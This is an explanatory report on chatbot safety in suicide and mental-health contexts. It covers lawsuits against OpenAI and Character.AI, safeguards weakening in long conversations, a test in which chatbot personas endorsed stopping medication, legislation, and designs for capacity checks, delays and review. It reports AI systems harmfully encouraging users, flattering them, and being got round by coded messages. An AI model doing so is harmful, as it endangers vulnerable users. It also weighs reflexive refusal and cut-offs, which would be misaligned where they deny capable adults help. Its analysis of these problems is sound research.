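They blame the failures partly on changes to OpenAI's rules. From July 2022, its guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI allegedly told it instead to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to quit the conversation. In February 2025, the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

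The first rule covered content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm, and a boy who says he feels hopeless is not asking for any of those. The complaint nevertheless presents the rule as a clear protection that OpenAI gave up to keep users engaged. Instructing a chatbot to keep talking with him is defensible, but answering his questions about methods is much harder to defend, and the 2024 instruction also barred the model from enabling self-harm. ChatGPT refused outright to supply the text of copyrighted books, so OpenAI knew how to make it refuse a particular kind of request.

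Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, and his parents link the increase to the February change. But his distress was also growing during those months, so the timing alone does not show that the new rule caused the increase.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied in court in November 2025. Its lawyers said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). They denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and pointed to risk factors from before he used it. They also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly asked people for help and been ignored. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing", according to Carrier Management (2025).

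The company also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. This argument may matter in court, but it is a weak defence of the safeguard, because the filters are there largely for people in a suicidal crisis, who are among those least likely to be put off by terms of use.

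The two accounts are partly compatible. The complaint describes replies that suggested getting help and then continued the conversation. If all of the 100 or so referrals were replies to flagged messages, about a quarter of the flagged messages received one. The referrals show that ChatGPT often detected the danger, but they do not excuse the other replies.

Adam told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This supports OpenAI's point about earlier risk, but it does not show whether he would have died that spring without the chatbot. OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check how fairly either side has described them.

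### The other lawsuits

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated *Raine* with about a dozen similar cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts 12. Five of the earliest eight cases were brought over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By December 1, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 cases before him, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

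A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it was not careless. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a service, in which case the families would have to rely on other claims, such as negligence. National Law Review cites two earlier rulings on social media that differ. A California court considered Facebook more like a service, while a federal court preferred to examine each feature separately. Under the federal court's approach, a jury could decide whether ChatGPT's memory, for example, was defective without classifying ChatGPT as a whole.

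The first prominent case of this kind was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14. She alleged that its chatbots had used sexual and abusive language with him and failed to intervene when he shared suicidal thoughts. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the company agreed to settle five families' lawsuits, including Garcia's and one over the death of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta. Settling ends the cases without a finding on whether the chatbots contributed to these deaths.

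In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that OpenAI had objected to a parallel case in a state court, so the ruling did little to establish who was to blame. On October 14, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints around the same time (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have also rejected a defence based on Section 230, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's developer has more difficulty arguing that somebody else wrote the words.

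### How safeguards weaken in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in longer ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, it said, a chatbot might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that breaks the company's rules.

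A chatbot produces each reply from the conversation so far. Training makes it likely to reply as a careful assistant would, but the earlier messages also affect the reply. Hengesbach and Winters quote an Anthropic researcher who gave this explanation. After two hundred warm and agreeable messages, another one fits the pattern better than a refusal does.

Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguard never weakened, because they give it more chances to fail. If it had a 1% chance of failing on each request, regardless of earlier ones, someone who made 100 such requests would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. In Canada, finding another assessor takes at least a phone call, but a chatbot user can ask again in seconds.

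Tests that use single questions miss both problems. The Raines' complaint cites OpenAI's published results for GPT-4o, which scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions when each test was one question. It scored 73.5% on a later test that used multi-turn conversations. The later test may also have contained harder questions, so conversation length might not explain the whole difference.

Hengesbach works for U.S. PIRG Education Fund and Winters for the Consumer Federation of America, both consumer groups. In their test, a researcher posed as an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with their antidepressants and psychiatrist. The researcher had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each of five Character.AI characters, four presented as therapists and one as a psychiatrist. Two of the five eventually supported coming off the medication and gave a plan for doing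 so.

One of these two, a "therapist", alternated between caution and encouragement. At the 48th message, when the user first suggested stopping their medication, it asked about side effects and whether they had talked to their doctor. About 15 messages later it praised their bravery. A few messages after that it again warned against stopping suddenly and recommended a doctor's guidance. But by around the 97th message it was giving them a schedule. When the user later mentioned that their psychiatrist thought the medication was good for them, it replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." The "psychiatrist" held out longer, and was still suggesting a conversation with a real psychiatrist after about 90 messages.

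The test shows that this can happen, but not how often. The user also became more determined as the conversation went on, so the characters may have been responding to what the user said rather than to the length of the chat. A better test would use an identically worded question at the fifth and 150th messages of hundreds of conversations, with neutral talk in between.

Some patients have good reasons to stop a medication, and a doctor can help them do it safely, but stopping on a chatbot's advice alone can be fatal. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a lawsuit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly planned her withdrawal from the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive.

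### Changes the companies made

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. A chatbot with that many users would have many suicidal users even if it had no effect on anyone, so the estimate does not show that ChatGPT made any of them suicidal.

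OpenAI had already begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason for longer before they reply. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls that let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT and alert them if the teenager may be in danger. A small team of trained staff reviews possible emergencies before an alert goes out. In January 2026 the company began predicting which users are under 18 from how they use their accounts, so it could apply stricter rules to them. It had said in August 2025 that it was exploring a way for users to name a trusted contact for emergencies. Character.AI went further and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025.

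Human review and alerts address the most obvious failure alleged in *Raine*. Adam disclosed his attempts hundreds of messages before he died, but the disclosures never reached a person who could help. However, parental alerts work only if a parent has linked the accounts, and they don't help an adult like Marta.

The published measurements mainly concern what the models say. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that clinicians who compared models' replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In an automated test, 91% of the updated model's replies met the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability in a set of long conversations.

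This is an improvement by OpenAI's own standards, but a better reply does not necessarily lead someone to stay alive or call a friend. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to follow users over time or compare suicide attempts among similar users before and after a change. No such results seem to exist.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, after most of these changes. His father's lawsuit, as described by The San Francisco Focal, alleges that Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Weeks later, it allegedly agreed to help him schedule posts to appear after his death. If the allegations are true, the changes did not protect a boy who had stated his intentions plainly, though one case cannot show that they failed in general.

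### What the laws require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to "companion chatbots", meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs through human-like conversation. Companies that offer one must have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If companies know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. A person harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

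New York's law took effect two months earlier and is simpler. Companies that offer AI companions must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also tell all users, not only minors, that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours during it. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

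In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed much stronger duties in draft rules on AI services that imitate human personalities. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to try to reach the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft also called for a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

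By OpenAI's count, Adam Raine received more than 100 referrals, which are the main thing the California and New York laws require when a user is suicidal. Under the Chinese draft, a person would have taken over the conversation. But that would require enough trained staff to be available at any hour, and at ChatGPT's scale, even one user in a thousand would mean 800,000 people a week.

American states are quickly adding chatbot laws. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026. By the end of July, 16 states had passed such laws. Many proposals focus on minors, partly because a White House order discouraging burdensome state AI laws exempted child safety.

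According to the report, there is little point in regulating companion apps separately from general chatbots, since people use both for emotional support and the risks come from features they share. Adam Raine started using a general chatbot for homework, and a law that covered only apps marketed as companions would not have applied to it.

### Whether liability would cut people off

The law professor Jess Miers and the law student Ray Yeh think these lawsuits and laws could leave suicidal people worse off. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, they argue that companies cannot prevent every suicide. If companies may be liable for any conversation followed by a death, Miers and Yeh expect them to protect themselves crudely, by making their chatbots respond to any sign of distress with a referral to 988, the American suicide and crisis line, or by ending the conversation.

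Many people who talk to chatbots about their feelings are unhappy but not in crisis. Nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek treatment, and some avoid crisis lines because they fear that someone will send the police. For such a person, an automatic referral may feel like another rejection. In a survey of more than 1,000 Replika users, 30 said the chatbot had helped them avoid suicide. This is some evidence of benefit, though the study had no comparison group and could not include users who had died.

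Miers and Yeh also argue that liability discourages companies from improving their detection of suicide risk. *Raine* lends this some support, because the parents' most damaging numbers come from OpenAI's own software. If OpenAI had never scanned Adam's messages, the 377 flags would not exist. Miers and Yeh suggest that lawmakers consider a shield from liability similar to Section 230.

Those who want stronger duties reply that companies have had the chance to act voluntarily. JCOTS points to social media, where it considers voluntary commitments largely ineffective. It admits there is little evidence so far that particular chatbot features cause harm across the population, but argues that waiting for conclusive evidence would leave people unprotected for years. Hengesbach and Winters want the law to treat chatbots as products and require safety tests before release. Matthew Bergman, whose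 organisation represents some of the families, says companies deliberately chose emotional intimacy over safety.

The two sides are partly arguing about different duties. A chatbot can refuse to discuss methods and still talk to someone about why they want to die, as a helpline volunteer would. So a duty to refuse information about methods, or a ban on advising users to hide suicidal thoughts from their families, would cut off few of the people Miers and Yeh are worried about. A duty to end the conversation is very different, and the Raines come close to demanding one when they say in their complaint that a reasonable system would have alerted the authorities and ended the discussion. If ChatGPT had simply ended it, Adam might have turned to his mother, or he might have had nobody left to tell.

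SB 243 is less drastic than its critics fear, since a company with a suitable protocol can let the conversation continue. The threat of large damages is more likely to have the effect they describe, because a company cannot know in advance which conversations a jury will blame. A narrower shield might help if it protected companies that detect a crisis and follow a published, independently tested protocol, but not those that detect one and do nothing. Companies would then have a reason to act on flags like those in *Raine*, and less reason to stop looking for them.

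Researchers could measure whether companies actually cut people off. They could send the same messages, some sad and some suicidal, to the same chatbots before and after a state's law takes effect, and record how often each chatbot refuses, refers the user to help or keeps talking. California's annual reports will not settle the question, because they will include the number of referrals but not the number of people who closed the chat when they saw one.

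## Capacity checks and waiting periods for AI advice

Each of the five legal cases combines the four safeguards differently. The table shows the current rules in four of them. The fifth, the English bill, never became law.

| | Capacity | Waiting period | Independent review | Undue influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Two doctors, and a psychiatrist only if one of them suspects impaired judgment | 15 days, with an exemption for patients likely to die sooner | No committee before or after the death | Two witnesses; coercion is a felony |
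| Netherlands and Belgium | The patient's doctor and an independent consultant | None in the Netherlands; a month in Belgium for patients not close to death | A committee after every reported death | Dutch consultants should see the patient alone |
| Canada | Two independent clinicians | None on Track 1; 90 days on Track 2 | None before the death; Ontario checks every file afterwards | Independent witness to the request |
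| Victoria | Two specially trained doctors | Nine days between first and last request | A permit before the death and a board afterwards | Doctors may not raise the subject until April 2027 at the latest |
| England and Wales (bill) | Two doctors and a panel | 7 days, then 14 more (48 hours for patients close to death) | A panel of three before the death | The panel must find that nobody pressured the patient |

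All five require the patient to have capacity and to ask voluntarily, and all involve at least two clinicians. The patient can withdraw at any point. The checks are binding because the patient cannot get the drug without passing them.

Assisted dying laws differ most in their waiting periods and outside review. Laws that require a wait usually shorten it for patients close to death, because delay harms them more. Victoria and the English bill require outside approval before the death, the Netherlands and Belgium require outside review after it, and Oregon requires neither.

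Capacity checks and waiting periods seem the easiest of the four safeguards to build into an AI adviser, since a chatbot can ask questions and software can track the days. One campaigner has already tried to automate the capacity check.

### The capacity test for the Sarco

Philip Nitschke, an Australian campaigner and former doctor, invented the Sarco, a capsule in which people can end their own lives. He wants software to replace the psychiatrists who assess whether applicants have the capacity to make that decision. Under his plan, reported in *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide* (Farrant, 2026), an applicant would talk to an avatar on a screen, and "the avatar will then decide" whether they have capacity. If they pass, the software would switch on the capsule for 24 hours, after which they would have to take the test again.

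In the 1990s, Nitschke built a machine that used three questions to check patients' competence under a short-lived law in Australia's Northern Territory, according to Prospect's *My appointment with Dr Death* (2025). The Sarco's first user, a 64-year-old American woman who died in Switzerland in 2024, saw a Dutch psychiatrist instead because the AI test was not ready, according to Gizmodo's *Controversial Swiss Suicide Pod Gets an AI-Powered Mental Fitness Upgrade*. Nitschke told Prospect that he had searched all over Europe for someone willing to approve her.

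In January 2026 he said early versions of the software worked but nobody independent had validated them. He hoped to run them alongside psychiatrists for the time being. In August his organisation, Exit International, announced that it had launched an AI assessment called Veronica at a workshop in London. Swiss authorities have said the capsule itself is incompatible with Swiss law.

Nitschke says he could hardly find a psychiatrist who liked the idea. Critics quoted by Farrant fear that the software could mistake emotional distress for informed consent. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decisions, said in 2021 that such a system would be a black box and might entrench existing biases. Bioethics Today's *The ‘Sarco Suicide Pod’ and Beyond* asks who would be responsible for the avatar's mistakes. This is unclear, whereas a doctor who wrongly approves a patient can lose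 her licence.

The 24-hour window is also a problem because it sets a latest time to act but no earliest one, the reverse of a waiting period. A third of the people who receive a prescription in Oregon never take the drug, and some keep it for years. But someone whose permission runs out tomorrow afternoon has a reason to use it today, especially if they are afraid of failing the next test.

Nitschke has also designed a version for couples, in which the software would assess both partners. Both could pass even if one had talked the other into it, because a capacity test can miss pressure.

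His strongest argument is that psychiatrists are unreliable too. He says he has seen cases where "the same patient, seeing three different psychiatrists, gets four different answers". Some evidence supports this. The American survey in 2000 found that forensic psychiatrists' moral views affected how strict a standard they wanted for assisted dying. In *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability*, three psychiatrists watched a video of each patient's interview and estimated how much the patient could work. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.43 for one group of patients and 0.44 for another. Ability to work is not the same as capacity to make a decision, but both require a psychiatrist to reach a judgment from an interview.

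Even if Nitschke is right about psychiatrists, software would have to outperform them, and researchers have only begun to compare the two.

### Language models as assessors

The closest comparison is a study from Turkey, where a court can ask a board of three specialists whether an adult needs a guardian. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026) wrote short summaries of 234 real cases, leaving out the board's conclusions. They gave each summary and the relevant law to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and asked each model to choose one of five outcomes, from no guardianship to full guardianship.

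The best model, Gemini, agreed with the board in 86.3% of cases, but a program that always recommended full guardianship would have agreed in 65.8%. Diagnosis also made many of the recommendations easy to predict, since 91% of the people with dementia received a recommendation of full guardianship.

The models did worst on 27 people who were old, disabled or seriously ill but for whom the board had recommended a form of guardianship that people request for themselves. They got 29.6% of these cases right, and mostly recommended full guardianship instead. The summaries were partly at fault because they left out whether the person had asked for a guardian. Aydogan and colleagues also suspect that the models gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people still had, whereas a capacity assessor is supposed to give more weight to abilities.

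When the researchers repeated the test about a month later, the models gave the same answer in 94% to 97% of cases. Software could therefore provide the consistency that Nitschke finds lacking in psychiatrists and still repeatedly misjudge patients with borderline capacity, who need an assessment most. The models also had an easier task than his avatar would, because specialists had already examined each person and written down what mattered, whereas the avatar would have to conduct the interview itself.

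Models can also be inconsistent in their reasoning. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 physicians and psychologists with seven models on decisions about support for people with neurodevelopmental disorders. In both groups, ratings of how well a patient functioned were not significantly associated with decisions about whether the patient qualified for support. The models reported more intellectual humility than the clinicians, but their reported humility was unrelated to their consistency.

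Software beats clinicians at some tasks of this sort. *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence* cites an algorithm that judged surgical patients' pain from their faces and got the exact score in 53% of cases, compared with 14.9% for nurses. Developers can check such an algorithm against what patients say about their own pain, but they have nothing equivalent for capacity. English law has not even settled what a person must understand in order to decide to end her life. The leading case, *Re Z*, concerned a woman who wanted to travel to Switzerland for an assisted death, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity decisions to end ones own life* (2025) points out that it left this question open. Whoever wrote an avatar's questions would therefore be settling it in place of the courts.

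Researchers have done much more work on suicide risk. Suicide risk and lack of capacity can each occur without the other, but this work shows how well models infer a user's state of mind from text. On average, they seem comparable to clinicians. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 identified 62% of the people with suicide plans and clinicians identified 53%, although a larger share of the clinicians' positive judgments were correct (70% against 60%).

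*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models on accounts based on 180 people's past experiences. Suicidal feelings were harder for the models to judge than partner violence or substance misuse. People often disclose such feelings indirectly, and a model that notices them also needs to respond to them. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), a general-purpose model frequently failed to acknowledge risk factors that users had expressed.

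### False alarms in a million conversations

Suppose a company runs a capacity detector on a million conversations, and the user lacks capacity for the decision under discussion in one in a thousand of them. The detector flags 90% of the users who lack capacity (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99% of those who have it unflagged (its specificity).

Right flags: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

Wrong flags: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

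Share of flags that are right: 900 ÷ 10,890 = about 8%

The detector also misses 100 people who lack capacity. It wrongly flags only 1% of users who have capacity, but there are so many such users that the false alarms far outnumber all the people who lack capacity.

The one-in-a-thousand rate is an assumption, though a plausible one. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Many people with psychosis can still make most of their own decisions, and people can lack capacity for other reasons, such as dementia.

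This problem is usually less severe for doctors, because the people they assess are much more likely to lack capacity. *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients* cites estimates of incapacity ranging from 2.8% of healthy older people to 68% of patients with learning disabilities. The same detector would perform very differently in these two groups.

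| Group | Share lacking capacity | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations (assumed) | 0.1% | 8% |
| Healthy older people | 2.8% | 72% |
| Patients with learning disabilities | 68% | over 99% |

A specificity of 99% may also be optimistic. When the Turkish study treated full guardianship as the condition to detect, the models' specificity was between 82% and 90%. At 90%, a million conversations would produce 99,900 wrong flags, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right.

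*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for a related task, detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Four of the six researchers worked for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Clinicians who didn't know the software's conclusions read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found signs of either in six. A language model used as a detector had flagged all six, plus five others, so 55% of its flags were right.

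That is a good result, but it depends on how common such signs are among users, and 1% of the Ash users in the sample showed them. If the rate were one in a thousand, only about 11% of the flags from a detector with the same specificity would be correct, even if it missed nobody. Six cases are also too few to establish that the detector misses nobody, and its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 54%. One Ash user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, the app's separate safety classifier did not react.

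A company could reduce wrong flags by checking only conversations about serious decisions. If 20,000 of the million conversations were of this kind and included all 1,000 users who lacked capacity, wrong flags would fall from 9,990 to 190, and 83% of flags would be right. But these conversations are difficult to recognise. A filter could easily miss Marta's questions about visas, valuations and the wording of her next message.

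If nine in ten flags are wrong, a flag should lead only to steps that a capable user would hardly mind. The chatbot could explain a point again in plainer words, or ask the user to describe what will happen if she goes ahead. Most users would also accept a switch to a slower model, which OpenAI makes in some sensitive conversations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

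Such responses also fit the Mental Capacity Act's duty to help people decide. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, the ‘support principle’ and assisted dying* (2026) discusses this duty in relation to learning disability. A chatbot may be good at this kind of help because it can explain the same thing many times, and it could help without deciding whether anyone has capacity.

Refusing to discuss the decision, telling a relative or freezing a payment would be much harder to justify. In the example, 9,990 capable adults would be subjected to such measures to protect 900 who lacked capacity, some of whom might also end up worse off. A second check by trained reviewers would help. If they confirmed 90% of the right flags and rejected 95% of the wrong ones, 62% of the remaining flags would be right. But if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, reviewers would have to read more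 than a million flagged conversations daily, nearly all from people who had not agreed to let a stranger read their messages.

How a model responds after detecting a problem can matter more than the detection itself. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) used a checklist to identify faults in a small OpenAI model's replies to Reddit posts expressing suicidal thoughts. Inattention appeared in 37.7% of its ordinary replies. The figure rose to 55.1% when the model had to classify the suicide risk without guidance on how to respond. With guidance, the figure fell to 1.2%, whether or not the model also classified the risk. This suggests that adding a capacity detector without such guidance could make a chatbot's replies worse.

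### When a delay helps

A waiting period avoids false alarms because it applies to everyone who wants to take a certain action, so nobody has to judge the person's state of mind. But many people who have already made up their minds must wait too.

The best evidence from outside medicine concerns American states that make people wait, usually for a few days, between buying a handgun and receiving it. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (2017), Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin compared states as they introduced and repealed these laws between 1970 and 2014. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%. Their results also suggested a reduction in suicides, but its size varied with the statistical method.

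Edwards, Nesson, Robinson and Vars found in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (2018) that handgun purchase delays reduced gun suicides by 2% to 5%, with no significant rise in other suicides. Unlike Luca and colleagues, they found no clear effect on homicide. States that pass such laws may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, so the size of the effects is uncertain. Still, most of the people whom the delay stopped do not seem to have died by another method.

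Waiting-period laws for gun purchases suit dangers that may pass within days. Someone who is furious or desperate on Friday may feel differently by Wednesday, and until then the shop cannot hand over the gun. The delay does nothing about people who already own a gun, and it would do little to stop someone who has felt that way for months.

Consumer law mostly lets people cancel after a purchase instead of making them wait before it. In the European Union, people can return most things they buy online within 14 days. In the United States, they can cancel many purchases from door-to-door sellers within three business days. Neither right covers the sale of a house. The law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed American businesses for *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), and most reported that few or no customers cancelled.

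Perhaps most customers were satisfied, but some may have been too embarrassed to admit that they were talked into a purchase, or may never have read the notice. A right to cancel protects only people who use it, whereas under Oregon's law a patient who does nothing after the first request does not get the drug. For someone who is wavering, this difference may matter more than the number of days.

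### Delaying advice, actions and payments

An AI company could make its chatbot wait before giving advice. If Marta asked whether to sell her house, the chatbot might offer to discuss the arguments now but decline to recommend anything for a week. This could slow her down a little, and if the chatbot kept a record of her reasons, it could ask a week later whether they still held. But she could still sell the house in the meantime, and the wait would also delay good advice, including any warning about romance fraud.

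The situation is different when an AI agent carries out the decision. If Marta had authorised an agent to accept an offer on the house or transfer the proceeds, the software could wait a fixed time before doing so. The delay would then apply to the act itself, as a gun waiting period does, at least while she relied on the agent.

Agents already include a weaker version of this. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, asked users for approval before significant steps such as placing an order or sending an email. Such a confirmation catches misunderstandings, such as when the agent has entered the wrong account number. It protects poorly against bad decisions, because a person who made a decision a minute ago will usually confirm it.

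People also stop reading approval requests. *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, a paper on the use of language models in medical consent, warns that patients may click through the process as they do with terms and conditions. An agent that asks for approval 40 times a day practically trains its user to press "yes". It would make more sense for the agent to book viewings and request valuations without asking, and to seek approval only for the few irreversible steps. It could ask about those on two different days, and not proceed if the user did not answer the second time.

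A right to cancel can also be a binding safeguard if someone can reverse the act. A company could let users undo anything its agent had done within 14 days, but it could only promise this for orders it controlled. For example, it could withdraw an advertisement for a user's house but could not recover money from someone who had emptied his account. A right to cancel also cannot help after a death.

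### Switching, urgency and continued persuasion

Users can avoid a delay by going elsewhere, even more easily than Canadian patients can change assessors. This objection is nearly decisive against delaying advice, unless every popular chatbot followed the same rule, but it is weaker against delaying actions. If Marta's agent held a transfer, she could log into her bank and send the money herself. Some people would not bother, though, and the gun studies suggest that even a modest obstacle can stop some of those who act on impulse. A delay at the bank would be a stronger safeguard, because it would apply whichever chatbot she had used, or if she had used none.

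Delay can also harm people who need to act quickly. A woman might ask an agent to move her savings out of an account she shares with a violent husband, and a 72-hour hold could leave her without money on the night she escapes. Oregon's exemption for urgent cases relies on a doctor's forecast, but an AI agent would have to take the user's word. That would defeat the purpose of the hold, because fraudsters routinely tell their victims that the matter is urgent, as the man Marta met online does when he says he will be ruined by June.

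The rule could instead depend on where the money is going. The woman leaving her husband wants to move her savings to an account in her own name, and could get them back at any time. Marta would be sending hers to someone else in another country. An agent could allow the first transfer at once and hold the second, without judging either woman's story. The rule would still delay some urgent, honest payments, such as a deposit for an operation abroad, so users would need a way to reach a human who could release the money.

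The third difficulty is that a chatbot, unlike a gun shop, can keep persuading the user throughout the waiting period. The effect of earlier conversations may also outlast the wait. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, some of GPT-4o's effect on political views lasted at least a month. Two weeks of further encouragement could easily leave Marta more determined than she was at first.

While an action was on hold, a company could stop its chatbot from bringing up the decision or urging the user to go ahead, but still let it answer the user's questions. This restriction would be easier to enforce than a delay on advice, because the company running the agent would know exactly when the wait had begun. It would not affect messages from other people or from another company's chatbot.

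### Marta's house

A capacity check would do almost nothing for Marta, because she has capacity. A good detector would not flag her, and if one did, it would be a false alarm. She would pass a check by an avatar like Nitschke's, and she might take the result as proof that her plan was sound.

A waiting period could do more, but only if it applied to the money transfer rather than the house sale. In England, either side can withdraw from a sale until they exchange contracts, which often takes months, so an extra fortnight before Marta's agent listed the house would add little. Sending the money, however, takes minutes. Since October 2024, British banks that reasonably suspect fraud have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual. The rules that make banks refund many victims of such fraud do not cover payments abroad, so Marta has even more reason to stop the transfer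 before it goes through.

Whether a hold is worth the inconvenience depends on what she might learn during it. On the arbitrary scale used earlier, selling now was worth 20 to her, and knowing the truth about the man beforehand would be worth 60. Suppose the inconvenience of a hold on the transfer subtracts 2, and let p be the chance that she learns the truth before the hold ends.

Value with a hold: (p × 60) + ((1 − p) × 20) − 2 = 18 + 40p

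The hold is worthwhile if this exceeds 20, which happens when p is above 5%. If Marta spent the three days as she has spent the past seven months, writing to the man in the evening and to the chatbot at two in the morning, p might well be lower. It would be much higher if the agent told her at the start of the hold that victims of romance fraud are often asked to send money to someone they have never met, and suggested she use the time to visit him or at least call her sister.

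## Independent review and limits on influence for AI advice

A waiting period alone does not change whom Marta talks to. Independent review would bring in another person, and limits on influence would restrict what the chatbot can say to her. Both are harder to build into an AI adviser than a delay, because someone has to judge the conversation.

### Three designs for review

An AI company could have a person or another model review its chatbot's advice on a serious decision before the chatbot gives it. The company could instead let reviewers read a sample of conversations afterwards, or face an investigation when a user has died or suffered serious harm.

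| Design | Reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Privacy cost | Independence from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person consulted first | Company staff or an outside professional | The current conversation, or what the user agrees to share | High, because a stranger reads about a decision still in progress | Low for staff, higher for an outsider |
| Second model consulted first | Another AI model | The same conversation or a summary | Low, unless the text goes to another company | None if the same developer made both |
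| Sampled review | Researchers, auditors or a regulator | What the chatbot said, but rarely what happened next | Moderate, since it affects few users | Depends on who draws the sample |
| Investigation after harm | A coroner or regulator | One person's full history and the outcome | High, but only for that person and the people she mentioned | High, if the investigator can demand records |

Consulting a person first is the closest equivalent of the English panel, but it would need a vast staff. If 2% of conversations concern serious decisions, as in the earlier example, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have two million to review. At 15 minutes each, the company would need 62,500 people working eight-hour days. Even with that staff, Marta probably wouldn't get her answer at two in the morning.

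Reviewing acts would be much more practical than reviewing advice. Few users ask an agent to send the price of a house abroad, so a company could afford to have a person speak to each of them first. But its own staff might have divided loyalties. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a since-replaced version of the company's rules for its models, listed protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as one of its three main goals. An outside adviser paid by the company, such as a solicitor, would be more independent, but she would know only what Marta told her, and Marta might not mention the man.

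### Whether a second model gives a second opinion

A second model could check every serious answer at little cost. How much it would help depends on why the first answer was wrong.

A model sometimes makes a mistake because a long, friendly conversation has weakened its safeguards. A fresh copy of the same model, given only a short neutral summary, may well catch the mistake. But if the first model writes the summary, it may leave out details such as a sister's objections.

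If the fault comes from training, a copy of the model will probably repeat it. A model from another company might do so too, since Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy across 11 models. Suppose two models each wrongly encourage the user in 10% of serious cases. Both will be wrong in 1% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 7% if the second model repeats 70% of the first one's errors.

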